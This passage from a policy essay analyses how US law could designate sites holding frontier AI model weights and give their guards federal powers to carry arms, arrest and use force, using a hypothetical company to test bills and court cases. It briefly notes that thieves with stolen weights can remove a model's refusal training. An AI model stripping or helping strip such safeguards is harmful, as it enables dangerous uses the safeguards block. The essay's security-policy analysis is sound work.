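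The authors may also have judged that better hardware would make force less necessary. Under RAND's 2024 measures, no more than 50 gigabytes a month could leave a fully isolated network, apart from weights sealed inside special hardware. At that rate, removing a one-terabyte model would take 20 months, or less if it were compressed. A stolen drive is also of little use to a thief if it is encrypted and the key is stored elsewhere. These protections can fail, but they weaken a company's case for shooting a thief.

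Guards also cannot protect everything worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems could leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Guards also cannot find what an engineer remembers by searching a bag. A proposal with limited space could reasonably focus on vetting and on limiting how much any one person knows.

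Secrecy is a weaker reason for a proposal to leave out the guards' powers. A public plan should not reveal how many guards are on duty at night or where they keep their rifles, but the powers don't need to be secret. DOE publishes its rules on arrest and deadly force, and they contain little that would help a thief break in.

Most of these proposals are about technology and strategy, and their writers may prefer to leave guards to lawyers. Aschenbrenner said he lacked the expertise to give a full account of the security needed. Leaving out the details is mostly fine for a government-owned site, since an agency can fill them in under an existing statute. It works less well for private sites, where the agency would have no statute to start from. Nevo's feasibility study could cover both kinds of site if it were instructed to identify the existing law that would apply to guards at each possible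 government site and to draft a bill for the companies' own sites.

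## Which AI facilities would qualify, and who would designate them

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants, so when Congress passed section 161A, the agency already knew where every eligible plant was and what it held. No federal agency licenses AI companies, so a statute for AI guards needs its own test for which facilities qualify and an official to apply it.

Recent AI bills contain several criteria that a drafter could borrow. Their sponsors wrote them to decide which companies must test models, publish safety plans or report accidents, where a mistake mostly means some paperwork for a company. Using them in a guard statute carries a greater risk, because a mistake could put rifles that a state has banned into a building that does not need them.

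To compare the tests, suppose that Ostrander trained its newest model with 6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The West Texas campus can perform 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, and the servers in Santa Clara can perform 10¹⁹. Ostrander took in $400 million last year and has spent $2 billion on AI over the past three years. Its model is better at breaking into computer systems than any model that the public can download.

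### Training compute

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill would make developers submit "advanced" AI systems to the Department of Energy (DOE) for testing, and it defines a system as advanced if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Ostrander's model, trained with 60 percent of that number, would not qualify. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

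One strong reason to doubt this test comes from Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That count includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

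A 10²⁶-FLOP test could therefore give federal powers to guards at a company that trains inefficiently and deny them to guards at a company that trained a better model with less compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also said that the line alone would miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed a line of 10²⁵ for regulating large developers.

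The lower threshold would cover Ostrander's model, but also older models that few thieves would still want, and it would need lowering again as training methods improved. An official would have trouble applying any such threshold unless the law required companies to disclose their training figures, because they usually keep them secret from competitors.

### Data center capacity

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* had a test for data centers as well as for models. It defined a covered data center as a set of machines in one place with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. Owners would have had to report their names and the locations of their facilities to the Commerce Department.

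A data center exactly at that threshold, running at full speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. The threshold is imprecise because the bill did not specify which kind of number the operations use. Nvidia's H100, a chip companies have used widely for training since 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a company would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. The same chip is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so about 50,000 would be enough.

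Ostrander's Texas campus would easily qualify. The Santa Clara building, with a tenth of the required capacity, would not, although a thief could steal the same weights there. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a capacity test tends to miss the smaller buildings where companies run models for customers. The test would also cover a huge data center that had never held a frontier model.

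### Company size and the FRONTIER Act's register

In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which sets a $500 million revenue test for large developers. Ostrander would not meet that test. Neither would a well-funded company that had trained an excellent model but had nothing to sell yet, even though its lack of revenue would not deter a thief.

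In July the two representatives introduced the part of the draft on frontier models as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A developer now counts as large if it has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, had revenue above $50 million over 36 months, and spent at least $1 billion on AI in that time. Ostrander meets the revenue and spending tests but not the compute test. An official in the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, which is the opposite of what is needed if capable models are starting to take less compute to train.

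Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department. If Ostrander began a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it would have to give its main business address and the address of every U.S. office. Developers would not have to list their data centers, so the Santa Clara servers might not appear on the register. The department would publish the list of registered developers. Publication is reasonable for a law about transparency, but a public list of the places that hold weights would be useful to thieves.

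Some of the bill's definitions would still help a drafter. The bill counts unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 72 hours. Its definition of property includes intangible property, which avoids doubt about whether a pattern of numbers is property. But it defines a model weight as a single numerical parameter, so a guard statute that used this definition without setting a minimum number of weights could cover a building that held a tiny, useless fragment of a model.

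### Dangerous capability

Senator Warner's S. 5061, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, would define covered models by what they can do. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, the bill covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would design and periodically revise the tests.

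Ostrander's model would probably qualify because of its hacking ability. The words "could be modified" suit a law about theft especially well, because a thief with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

The timing of registration works less well for deciding which facilities need guards. Developers would have to register a model and give the National Security Agency access to it before introducing it into commerce. If Ostrander kept its best model for its own researchers, it might never have to do either, even though that model's weights could be the ones most worth stealing.

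Capability tests also require a model to test, and weights can be valuable before training ends. Kaplan discusses an earlier measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be, but it does not reflect the later stage in which models learn to do things like write code. Such a forecast could justify temporary protection during training, but the official should decide again after testing the finished model.

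### Guards in the bills, and where the bills stand

None of these proposals appears to deal with guards. Neither the 2024 bill nor the Hawley-Blumenthal bill mentions them, and neither does the sponsors' account of the FRONTIER Act, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A summary of the Great American AI Act, also from Trahan's office, describes voluntary standards for AI security, with examples such as tampering with models.

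The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America’s AI Future* (2026) comes closest. It describes a committee that would develop best practices for "securing access to AI models and AI model labs". These could include advice about guards, but they could not give guards the power to make arrests.

| Proposal | Main test | Would it cover Ostrander? | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
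| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | 10²⁰ operations per second, for buildings | Texas yes, Santa Clara no | Lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10²⁶ training operations | No | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Revenue above $500 million | No | Draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
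| FRONTIER Act's register | More than 10²⁶ training operations, plus revenue and spending | No, until it starts a larger training run | In a House committee |
| Senator Warner's S. 5061 | Dangerous capability | Probably, once it plans a release | Introduced in July 2026 |

Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no action on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill since its referral to committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August, Representative Subramanyam was pressing for the committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). House committees had approved 11 AI bills by September 17, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

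None of the five bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Those still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so a sponsor who wants to add a section on guards will probably add it to a new bill.

### Following the weights

A guard statute should first define which weights it covers, then cover the buildings that hold them. The danger comes from the weights, and a company can copy them to a new building in an afternoon. If the law designated buildings by size, the guards at Ostrander's large Texas site would keep their powers after the company had deleted every copy there, and the guards at its small Santa Clara site would never get any, even though that site holds the weights.

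If protection applies wherever the weights are, an engineer who takes a copy home on a laptop could turn an apartment into a federally protected site. To prevent this, the law can exclude homes and require the company to keep its weights out of them. Large models also run on many machines at once, each holding part of the weights, so a room should count if it holds enough of them to run the model, or to rebuild it with little further training.

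Ordinary guards may be enough for a warehouse of encrypted backups, but the room that holds the decryption keys may need better guards, even if it contains no weights.

### Rented rooms, extra copies and public weights

For a shared building like the one in Santa Clara, the designation should include a floor plan. The designated area should cover Ostrander's rooms and any shared area the landlord agrees to include, but not the other tenants' offices.

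Another of Warner's bills, on data centers, shows the problem with a vague definition. It would define an AI data center partly as a structure "at least 20 percent of which" is used for AI. King & Spalding notes that the bill does not explain how to calculate the 20 percent. Whether the Santa Clara building qualifies could depend on whether the share is measured by floor space, electricity or computing power.

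If an AI company rents servers from a cloud provider, the provider would have to join the application and keep the weights in the designated rooms, because it may otherwise move customers' files between buildings automatically. If the provider also employs the guards, its guards would need the authority to carry arms and make arrests.

Every extra copy gives a thief another target. If Ostrander obtained strong powers for its guards in Texas but left security unchanged for the copy in Santa Clara, a sensible thief would target the Santa Clara copy. The company should have to tell the government, in confidence, where every usable copy is and how it protects the ones outside covered sites. This requirement might also persuade it to keep fewer copies.

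Weights that anyone can download do not need guards. The FRONTIER Act's cybersecurity rule reflects this by applying only to "nonpublic" weights. The compute tests do not make this distinction, so they would cover a large model whose weights are already public. But if Ostrander trained a public model further to break into computer systems and kept the new weights private, those weights could deserve protection even though the originals did not.

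If a rival published a model that was just as good at hacking as Ostrander's, stealing Ostrander's would no longer give an attacker much extra ability. The test should therefore compare a model with those already public, and the guards' special powers should end once a public model matches it. The company might still lose a lot of money in a theft, but so might a jeweler, and Congress has not given jewelers' guards federal powers.

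### Four ways to choose the sites

Licensing would give the government the most knowledge and control. An official could review the security plan before weights arrived, as the NRC does before a plant opens. But Congress would first have to decide whether companies need permission to build frontier models, which is a much larger question than whether their guards may make arrests. Tying a guard bill to that decision could delay it for years.

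Registration is easier and would give an official a list of companies to contact. It should not automatically give guards the power to carry weapons or make arrests, because a form does not show whether a building needs armed guards or whether its guards are competent.

The government could also pick sites one at a time, without a general test. It did something similar with export controls in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's model Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objects that the government had to improvise with powers designed for other things, and that the company got no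 due process.

Voluntary application, the method in section 161A, fits guards best because extra powers are useful only to a company that wants them, and the government can ask for inspections and training in return. Few nuclear plants have applied for the special gun permissions, which suggests that companies do not apply just because they can.

A careless company may never apply, which is a weakness of relying on applications. Congress would need a separate security law to deal with that, because giving legal powers to an unwilling company's guards would not make the company hire better ones.

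The statute would need a faster route for urgent cases, such as a company that discovers a credible plot against its building before it has finished applying for designation. It could allow a temporary designation of up to 45 days, based on a limit in the FRONTIER Act. That act would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a dangerous model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full one, with a hearing and court review.

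### Critical infrastructure and the White House accord

Some people want the government to designate AI a critical infrastructure sector, a formal category for industries the country depends on. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation. Their proposed sector would include model weights, data centers and chips. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would lead its protection against cyberattacks.

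The strongest argument for covering frontier models is that an attack on a few widely used ones could disrupt many other industries at once. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that frontier models would probably be covered one day, either in a new sector or an existing one such as information technology. He noted that the space and cloud computing industries had made similar requests, and he expected a bureaucratic fight over who would lead.

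Making AI a critical infrastructure sector would give companies security software, threat intelligence and help with incidents, often for free, but it would not give their guards new powers. The 16 existing sectors include commercial facilities such as hotels and stadiums, whose guards still work under state law. A sector is too broad a category for deciding which guards may be armed, since this one would include chip factories that have never held a model's weights.

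The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

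A voluntary accord cannot override California's rifle ban or let a guard make a federal arrest. The auditors could still help by checking whether a company's list of its copies is complete. Ostrander is not among the six companies, so it would have to arrange such a check itself.

### Who should decide

The bills would give the main role to different agencies. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put DOE in charge, and the FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department. According to Roll Call, a "kill switch" bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran would have CISA decide which companies and models the bill covers.

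Designating a facility would require deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to qualify and, separately, whether a particular building needs guards with federal powers. The Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, could make the first decision, and DOE could make the second.

Neither the Commerce Department nor DOE is an ideal choice. Bullock doubts that Commerce would treat AI safety as a priority under its current secretary. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticizes how little that bill does to set up the under secretary's office. DOE may be a customer of the companies it would be judging. Requiring both departments to agree would reduce these risks but cause some delay, and the separate inspectorate could still suspend a site that performed badly.

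### Congress's power over private sites

The Constitution lets Congress make rules for federal property, which helps support the guards' powers at Pantex. For a private campus, Congress would rely mainly on its power to regulate commerce among the states. The AI bills already rely on that power. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill applies to systems for use in "interstate or foreign commerce" and defines that phrase as the federal gun laws do.

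Ostrander sells access to its model across state lines, so its weights are plainly part of interstate commerce. A model it uses only internally is a harder case. In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), a federal appeals court reversed the conviction of a programmer who had taken a bank's trading software, partly because the bank had never meant to sell the software. The court was interpreting the trade secrets statute, not the Constitution, and Congress widened the statute later that year. A drafter should therefore expressly cover models that companies use only internally, if that use affects interstate commerce.

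Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there was not an economic activity and the law required no link to interstate commerce. Guarding a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars is much closer to commerce, but Congress should still require that link in each case, especially for a new federal crime of trespass.

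Congress should also be able to override state gun laws. The Supreme Court explained in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that a federal law can displace state law if it regulates private parties, which includes giving them a right to do something. A clause letting guards carry a rifle would meet that condition, unlike one ordering California to rewrite its own rifle ban.

The power of arrest is less certain, because Ostrander's guards would be using federal authority without a federal employer or contract. Courts have sometimes objected when Congress gave government power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. The guards would have much less discretion than those coal companies, because they would enforce laws that Congress wrote, under an official who could remove their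 authority. No court appears to have ruled on an arrangement quite like this one, so Congress should make the official's control explicit.

A company that applies can agree to surprise inspections as a condition of designation. Another reason to get the landlord's signature is that inspectors who entered an unwilling landlord's building could face claims under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches.

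### A draft designation clause

This clause would accompany the earlier ones on firearms and oversight. It defines "the Secretary" in all three as the Secretary of Energy. It excludes government-owned sites, which agencies can guard under existing law.

1. **Weights.** "Covered weights" are nonpublic model weights, complete enough to run a model or to rebuild it with little further training. The company must use the model, or intend to use it, in a way that affects interstate or foreign commerce, including through internal research.
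2. **Danger.** The Secretary of Commerce must find in writing that the model, with its safeguards removed, could substantially help someone to kill many people or severely damage critical infrastructure. It must offer substantially more help than any model whose weights are public.
3. **Site.** A covered site consists of the rooms, entrances and outdoor areas, marked on a plan, that the company needs to protect covered weights or the keys that unlock them. It may not include a home.
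4. **Application.** The company that controls the weights may apply to the Secretary. It must list every place that holds a usable copy and explain how it protects the places outside the plan.
5. **Other owners.** The owner of the premises, and anyone else who occupies an area on the plan, must agree in writing. A cloud provider that stores the weights must join the application and keep them in the marked rooms.
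6. **Decision.** The Secretary must decide within 90 days and give written reasons. The Secretary may approve a site only if ordinary guards under state law could not adequately protect it. The applicant may appeal to a federal court.
7. **Early and urgent cases.** If the company plans to use more than 10²⁵ operations in training, the Secretary may designate the site before training ends, based on a forecast of the model's abilities. This designation lasts until 90 days after training ends. If a credible threat leaves no time for a full review, the Secretary may designate a site once for 45 days. The fifth paragraph still applies.
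8. **New copies.** The company must report a new usable copy before making it, or within 24 hours in an emergency. The place that receives the copy is not a covered site until the Secretary adds it.
9. **Publicity.** The Secretary must publish the number of covered sites in each state but keep the full list confidential. Signs at each entrance must warn that unauthorized entry is a federal crime, without stating what is inside. The Secretary must tell the local police.
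10. **End.** A designation lasts up to five years. It ends sooner if the covered weights and keys leave the site, if the company publishes the weights, or if the Secretary of Commerce withdraws the finding in the second paragraph. After a leak, the Secretary of Commerce must review that finding within 30 days.

Ostrander could apply for both sites under this clause even though its model falls below 10²⁶ operations. In Texas, the plan would probably cover the hall with the weights, the main gate and the road between them, but it could leave out the cafeteria and the visitors' parking lot.

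Ostrander would have to negotiate with its landlord in Santa Clara. If the landlord agreed to include the server room but not the lobby, the covered site would end at Ostrander's door. A guard who stopped the engineer outside that door might have no more authority than before, so Ostrander would want to move its searches inside. If the landlord refused, Ostrander would have to rely on its present powers or move the weights.

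Ostrander might also lose the designation through no fault of its own. If another company published an equally capable model the following spring, the Secretary of Commerce would have to withdraw the finding. The guards could keep their jobs and their ordinary pistols, but any banned rifles would have to be removed within 30 days of the withdrawal.

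## Arrest and deadly force when the thing guarded can be copied

The draft clauses on firearms, sites and oversight would let Ostrander's guards carry approved rifles under federal inspection. They do not settle whom a guard may arrest, or whether a guard may shoot an engineer who runs for the parking lot with a drive.

The Constitution limits Congress's power to let guards shoot. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable seizures, and it would probably bind guards who make arrests under federal authority.

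### What *Garner* allows

The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) reasoned that shooting a suspect is a seizure and so must be reasonable. Police may therefore shoot a fleeing suspect only if they have good reason to think the suspect seriously endangers others and the shot is necessary to prevent escape. The officer must also give a warning where feasible.

In that case, a police officer shot a boy who had taken ten dollars and a purse, though the officer was reasonably sure he was unarmed. The majority noted that only 3.8 percent of burglaries between 1973 and 1982 involved violent crime. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, looked at the total instead, citing government figures of 2.8 million violent crimes committed during burglaries in the same years. An argument for shooting to protect weights has to rest on total harm, as hers did, because most thefts of weights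 would probably kill nobody but one might kill a great many people.

The majority's reasoning leaves some room for that argument. The main harm when a burglar gets away is that a crime may go unpunished, but an engineer who gets away with the weights can copy them within hours, and a later arrest would not undo the damage.

Other parts of the opinion make the argument harder. The majority observed that an officer at the scene cannot know the precise value of stolen property, and a guard looking at a drive knows even less about its value. The majority also gave weight to police forces' own rules, only 7.5 percent of which expressly allowed shooting any felon. A court reviewing a rule for AI guards could give similar weight to federal agencies' rules. The Department of Justice forbids its officers to shoot solely to stop a fleeing suspect, and tells them not to use deadly force against people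 who threaten only property.

*Garner* limits the government, not private citizens. A Texas guard with no public authority can try to justify shooting a thief under the state's law about theft at night. If Congress gave the same guard a federal power of arrest, the Constitution would probably forbid the shooting, so federal authority could leave Texas guards less free to shoot than they are now.

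### Property the military may kill to protect

Department of Defense Directive 5210.56, *Arming and the Use of Force* (2016), lets the department's personnel use deadly force to protect three categories of property.

| Category | Who decides what belongs in it | Examples | What personnel may prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets vital to national security | The President | Nuclear weapons, nuclear command facilities, restricted areas that contain "sensitive codes" | Actual theft or sabotage |
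| Inherently dangerous property | The commander on the scene | Portable missiles, explosives, chemical agents, dangerous germs and toxins | Actual theft or sabotage |
| National critical infrastructure | The President | Public utilities vital to health or safety | Sabotage or destruction, but not theft |

Each category requires a danger to life. For the first, the President must determine that theft or sabotage would both seriously jeopardize a national defense mission and create an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm. The directive defines "imminent" more by circumstances than by a fixed period. This slightly strengthens the case for including weights, since a thief might need weeks to do harm with them.

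The mention of sensitive codes is a precedent for protecting information, which the Department of Energy's deadly-force rule for nuclear sites does not cover. An older Army rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Deadly force*, went further. It allowed such force against threatened theft or espionage aimed at "property or information" that a commander or other competent authority had specified as vital to national security.

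The President may designate property outside the Defense Department, so in theory the first category could include Ostrander's weights. That would not help Ostrander's guards, because the directive's permission to shoot applies to "DoD personnel", which it defines as military personnel and the department's civilian employees. Its rules on carrying firearms cover contractors too, but their contracts must also require them to follow state and local law.

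A drafter could still borrow the military's way of telling guards what they are protecting. The Department of the Navy's *SECNAVINST 5500.37* (2019) requires a specific designation for each vital asset and makes senior officials keep current lists. A guard should not have to decide on the spot whether a model is dangerous enough to justify deadly force. The second category would fit poorly because it leaves that decision to whoever is in command at the time.

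### Are weights like plutonium?

DOE treats the theft of enough plutonium as a threat to life in itself. Supporters of a similar rule for weights can point out that the draft designation clause covers only sites with very dangerous models. Police can perhaps recover all of the plutonium stolen from a site, but they can never be sure they have found every copy of a stolen file.

Opponents can answer that weights injure no one by themselves. To cause mass harm with them, a thief needs suitable computers, somebody who wants to do it, and often materials or skills that no model can supply. Supporters may reply that plutonium also has to be made into a bomb. That is fair, but physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, and DOE bases its categories on that knowledge. Nobody has a comparable measure of how many deaths a stolen model would cause.

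Opponents also note that Ostrander would still have its weights after the theft, and that a rival might soon publish an equally capable model. The first point is weak because the company's copy does nothing to reduce the danger from the thief's copy. The second is stronger, because if a guard kills the engineer in March and a rival publishes an equivalent model in September, the shooting has delayed access to a model that capable by six months.

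Most ways to steal weights are remote, and permission to shoot would not block any of them. Supporters can argue that better network defenses may push thieves toward the building, where guards can act. They may be right, but better defenses at the door would also stop most of those thieves.

Guards and engineers have other ways to stop a theft. Encryption can make a stolen drive useless, and cutting the power or the network cable stops an intruder who is copying files from a running server. Supporters would reply that an insider may have made a usable copy, and that cutting the power does nothing about a drive already in someone's pocket. But a company can take the less drastic precaution of not letting any engineer make a usable copy alone, and a right to shoot would make companies more comfortable neglecting it.

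The most serious difficulty is identifying a thief. Monitors at a gate can detect plutonium by its radiation, but a drive full of weights looks the same as a drive full of photographs, and a phone can also hold a lot of data. If 500 people leave the Texas campus every day and the exit system wrongly flags one in 10,000, the guards will deal with about 18 false alarms a year. If a real thief appears once a decade, that is more than 180 false alarms for each theft. Nearly everyone will stop when asked. Someone who runs may have stolen the weights, or may just be frightened or hiding something embarrassing.

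For now, a statute should therefore let guards of model weights use deadly force only against threats to life. If better evidence later showed that the theft of one model could lead to thousands of deaths, Congress could add a narrow exception. It should apply only when the President has named the weights in advance, the exit system has confirmed that the device holds a usable copy, and the guard has given a warning and has no other way to stop the thief. A court would still decide whether the shooting satisfied *Garner*.

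### Four incidents

The table shows whether a guard could shoot in four situations. The second column applies DOE's rule as if it listed weights alongside plutonium, which it does not.

| Incident | DOE's rule, extended to weights | Rule limited to threats to life | Texas law | California law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An armed intruder threatens people in the server hall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
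| An unarmed engineer runs off with a drive | Yes, if nothing less would work | No | Possibly, at night | No |
| Protesters cut the outer fence | No, unless they reasonably appear to be about to steal or sabotage the weights | No | Very unlikely, even at night | No |
| Someone abroad copies the weights over the network | Nobody to shoot | Nobody to shoot | Nobody to shoot | Nobody to shoot |

The rules begin to differ once an armed intruder turns to leave. Under the Defense Department's directive, a person who is running for cover with a weapon may still pose an imminent danger. If the intruder drops the rifle and runs with a drive, a rule limited to threats to life normally requires the guard to stop shooting. *Garner* would give the guard more latitude if the intruder had already shot someone, because it allows force to stop the escape of a person who has committed a violent crime. The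 statute could still set a stricter limit than the Constitution requires.

A guard may order the engineer to stop, and may block the way and use reasonable force to seize the drive. If the engineer reaches a car, the guard should write down the license plate and call the police. The Justice and Defense departments forbid firing just to disable a vehicle that threatens nobody.

Some states may move toward Texas's position on property. According to the State of Tennessee, a law that took effect there on July 1, 2026, "lowers the standard for use of deadly force to protect property". It would not help a data center guard much because, according to Police Magazine, it applies only to people in a place where they lawfully reside. The Tennessee Code Annotated also rules out this defense if the person shot was facing away, as a fleeing engineer would be.

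The Texas Penal Code's *Deadly Force to Protect Property* allows deadly force to prevent "criminal mischief during the nighttime", which could include protesters cutting a fence. But the law also requires that deadly force be immediately necessary, and a guard who could call for help or wait behind a locked door would have trouble showing that it was.

A private guard force could not handle a large protest. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* reports that in November 2026 Dutch police arrested hundreds of people after a protest at a Microsoft data center site turned violent, and seized break-in tools. Ten guards with a power of arrest could not have done that, and would have done better to protect the inner doors and leave the fence to the police.

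In a remote theft, guards can help by disconnecting the building if they act fast enough. Copying one terabyte takes about two hours and 13 minutes at one gigabit per second, but about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second. Guards who have to telephone an executive for permission may lose most of those 13 minutes. Ostrander should decide beforehand who may cut the connection, and accept that a false alarm will interrupt service to its customers.

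### Crimes that guards could enforce

DOE's guards can make arrests only for a closed list of crimes, most of which involve federal property. A list for AI guards could include crimes under laws that also protect private companies.

| Federal crime | When it fits | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets, 18 U.S.C. 1832 | Someone copies or carries off weights for the economic benefit of anyone but the owner, knowing it will hurt the owner | May miss a person who leaks weights on principle |
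| Economic espionage, 18 U.S.C. 1831 | The thief means to benefit a foreign government or its agents, or knows that the theft will | A guard can rarely tell whom the thief works for |
| Computer intrusion, 18 U.S.C. 1030 | Someone gets into a computer without permission | May miss an employee who misuses permitted access |
| Interception of communications, 18 U.S.C. 2511 | Someone hides a recorder in a meeting room | The culprit has usually left before anyone finds it |
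| Arson and bombing, 18 U.S.C. 844(i) | Someone uses fire or explosives on property used in interstate commerce, such as a generator | Does not cover bolt cutters |

The gap in the intrusion law comes from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a database. The Supreme Court held that this was not a crime under section 1030 because the officer was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. An engineer whose job includes handling the weights could make the same argument.

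A recent case shows why the list should include interception. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on about September 30. Someone had plugged it into a USB port about two days earlier. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, as Tucker (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*.

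Guards need a power of arrest mainly when they catch someone in the act. In the engineer's case, the company first had to work out who had planted the recorder. The engineer had a one-way ticket out of the country, according to a court filing described in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026). A suspect with a ticket can be gone in a day, but the FBI made the arrest in time.

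Even then, trade-secret theft is hard to recognize at a door. The guard would need reasonable grounds to believe that the drive holds secret information and that the engineer means to misuse it. Congress could make the guard's job easier by making it an offense to knowingly take a storage device out of the marked rooms against a posted rule. The guard could see that happen without knowing what was on the device. The penalty should be light, because the offense would cover careless people as well as thieves.

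A new trespass offense would serve the same purpose at the fence. The Strategic Petroleum Reserve's trespass law is a suitable model for the basic misdemeanor. A separate felony could cover people who break in to steal or damage weights, so that prosecutors would not have to stretch the sabotage statutes as they did after the Y-12 break-in.

### How far guards may go, and when the police take over

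Under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, guards at the National Security Agency (NSA) may use their powers in streets and open areas up to 500 feet beyond the boundary. The U.S. Code's *Security personnel at Agency installations* allows CIA guards 500 yards, three times as far. In this outer zone, guards at both agencies must be able to point to specific facts showing that they need to act against actual or threatened physical damage or injury.

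That condition would be wrong for theft of weights, because an engineer who copies a file has damaged nothing. A fixed zone would also be awkward in Santa Clara, where 500 yards might include dozens of other businesses. A better rule would let guards follow a person they have just seen leave the site, up to a set distance, but give them no power over passersby.

NSA guards may drive someone they have caught as far as 30 miles to hand them over to law enforcement. In West Texas, the nearest sheriff's office could be farther away than that. DOE tells its guards to hand people over "as soon as practicable", which suits remote sites but sets no time limit. A private company should not be able to hold someone all afternoon, so an AI statute should add a deadline in hours.

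### Protesters

Protesters are the people an AI guard would be most likely to arrest. By early August 2026, police had arrested at least 37 people that year for protesting against data centers, most of whom had acted peacefully, according to Morales (2026), in *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting*. In Claremore, Oklahoma, police arrested a man who spoke a few seconds past a three-minute limit at a city council meeting, and the city charged him with trespassing, according to 404 Media's *Man Opposing Data Center Arrested for Speaking Slightly Too Long*.

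Critics also worry about surveillance. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a bulletin from an intelligence center inside the Philadelphia Police Department. After searching social media, the center concluded that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking data centers. It treated "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of that risk, though it acknowledged that it had no specific information about plans to attack local sites. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer, objected that the center was associating people who have legitimate political concerns with terrorists.

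Some of the danger is real, as the shots fired at the Indianapolis councillor's house showed. But keeping files on people who complain about electricity prices would not help guards secure an entrance.

A trespass offense should therefore apply only inside a marked boundary, and only to people who know they may not enter. If Ostrander held a public meeting in its cafeteria, which lies outside the covered site, a resident would not commit a federal crime by speaking for too long. The drafter should also leave out the ban on photography that DOE's guards enforce. People can photograph a data center from the road, and reporters and neighbors have good reasons to do so.

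### Whistleblowers

An engineer carrying a drive to a federal investigator looks just like a thief. Federal law (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)) protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. It does not protect giving the secret to a journalist or reporting a danger that breaks no law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but only at developers that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which Ostrander has not done.

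Making it a crime to carry storage devices off the premises could make things worse by giving the company grounds to have its critics arrested. Exempting anyone who claims to be a whistleblower would protect too many people, because thieves would make the same claim.

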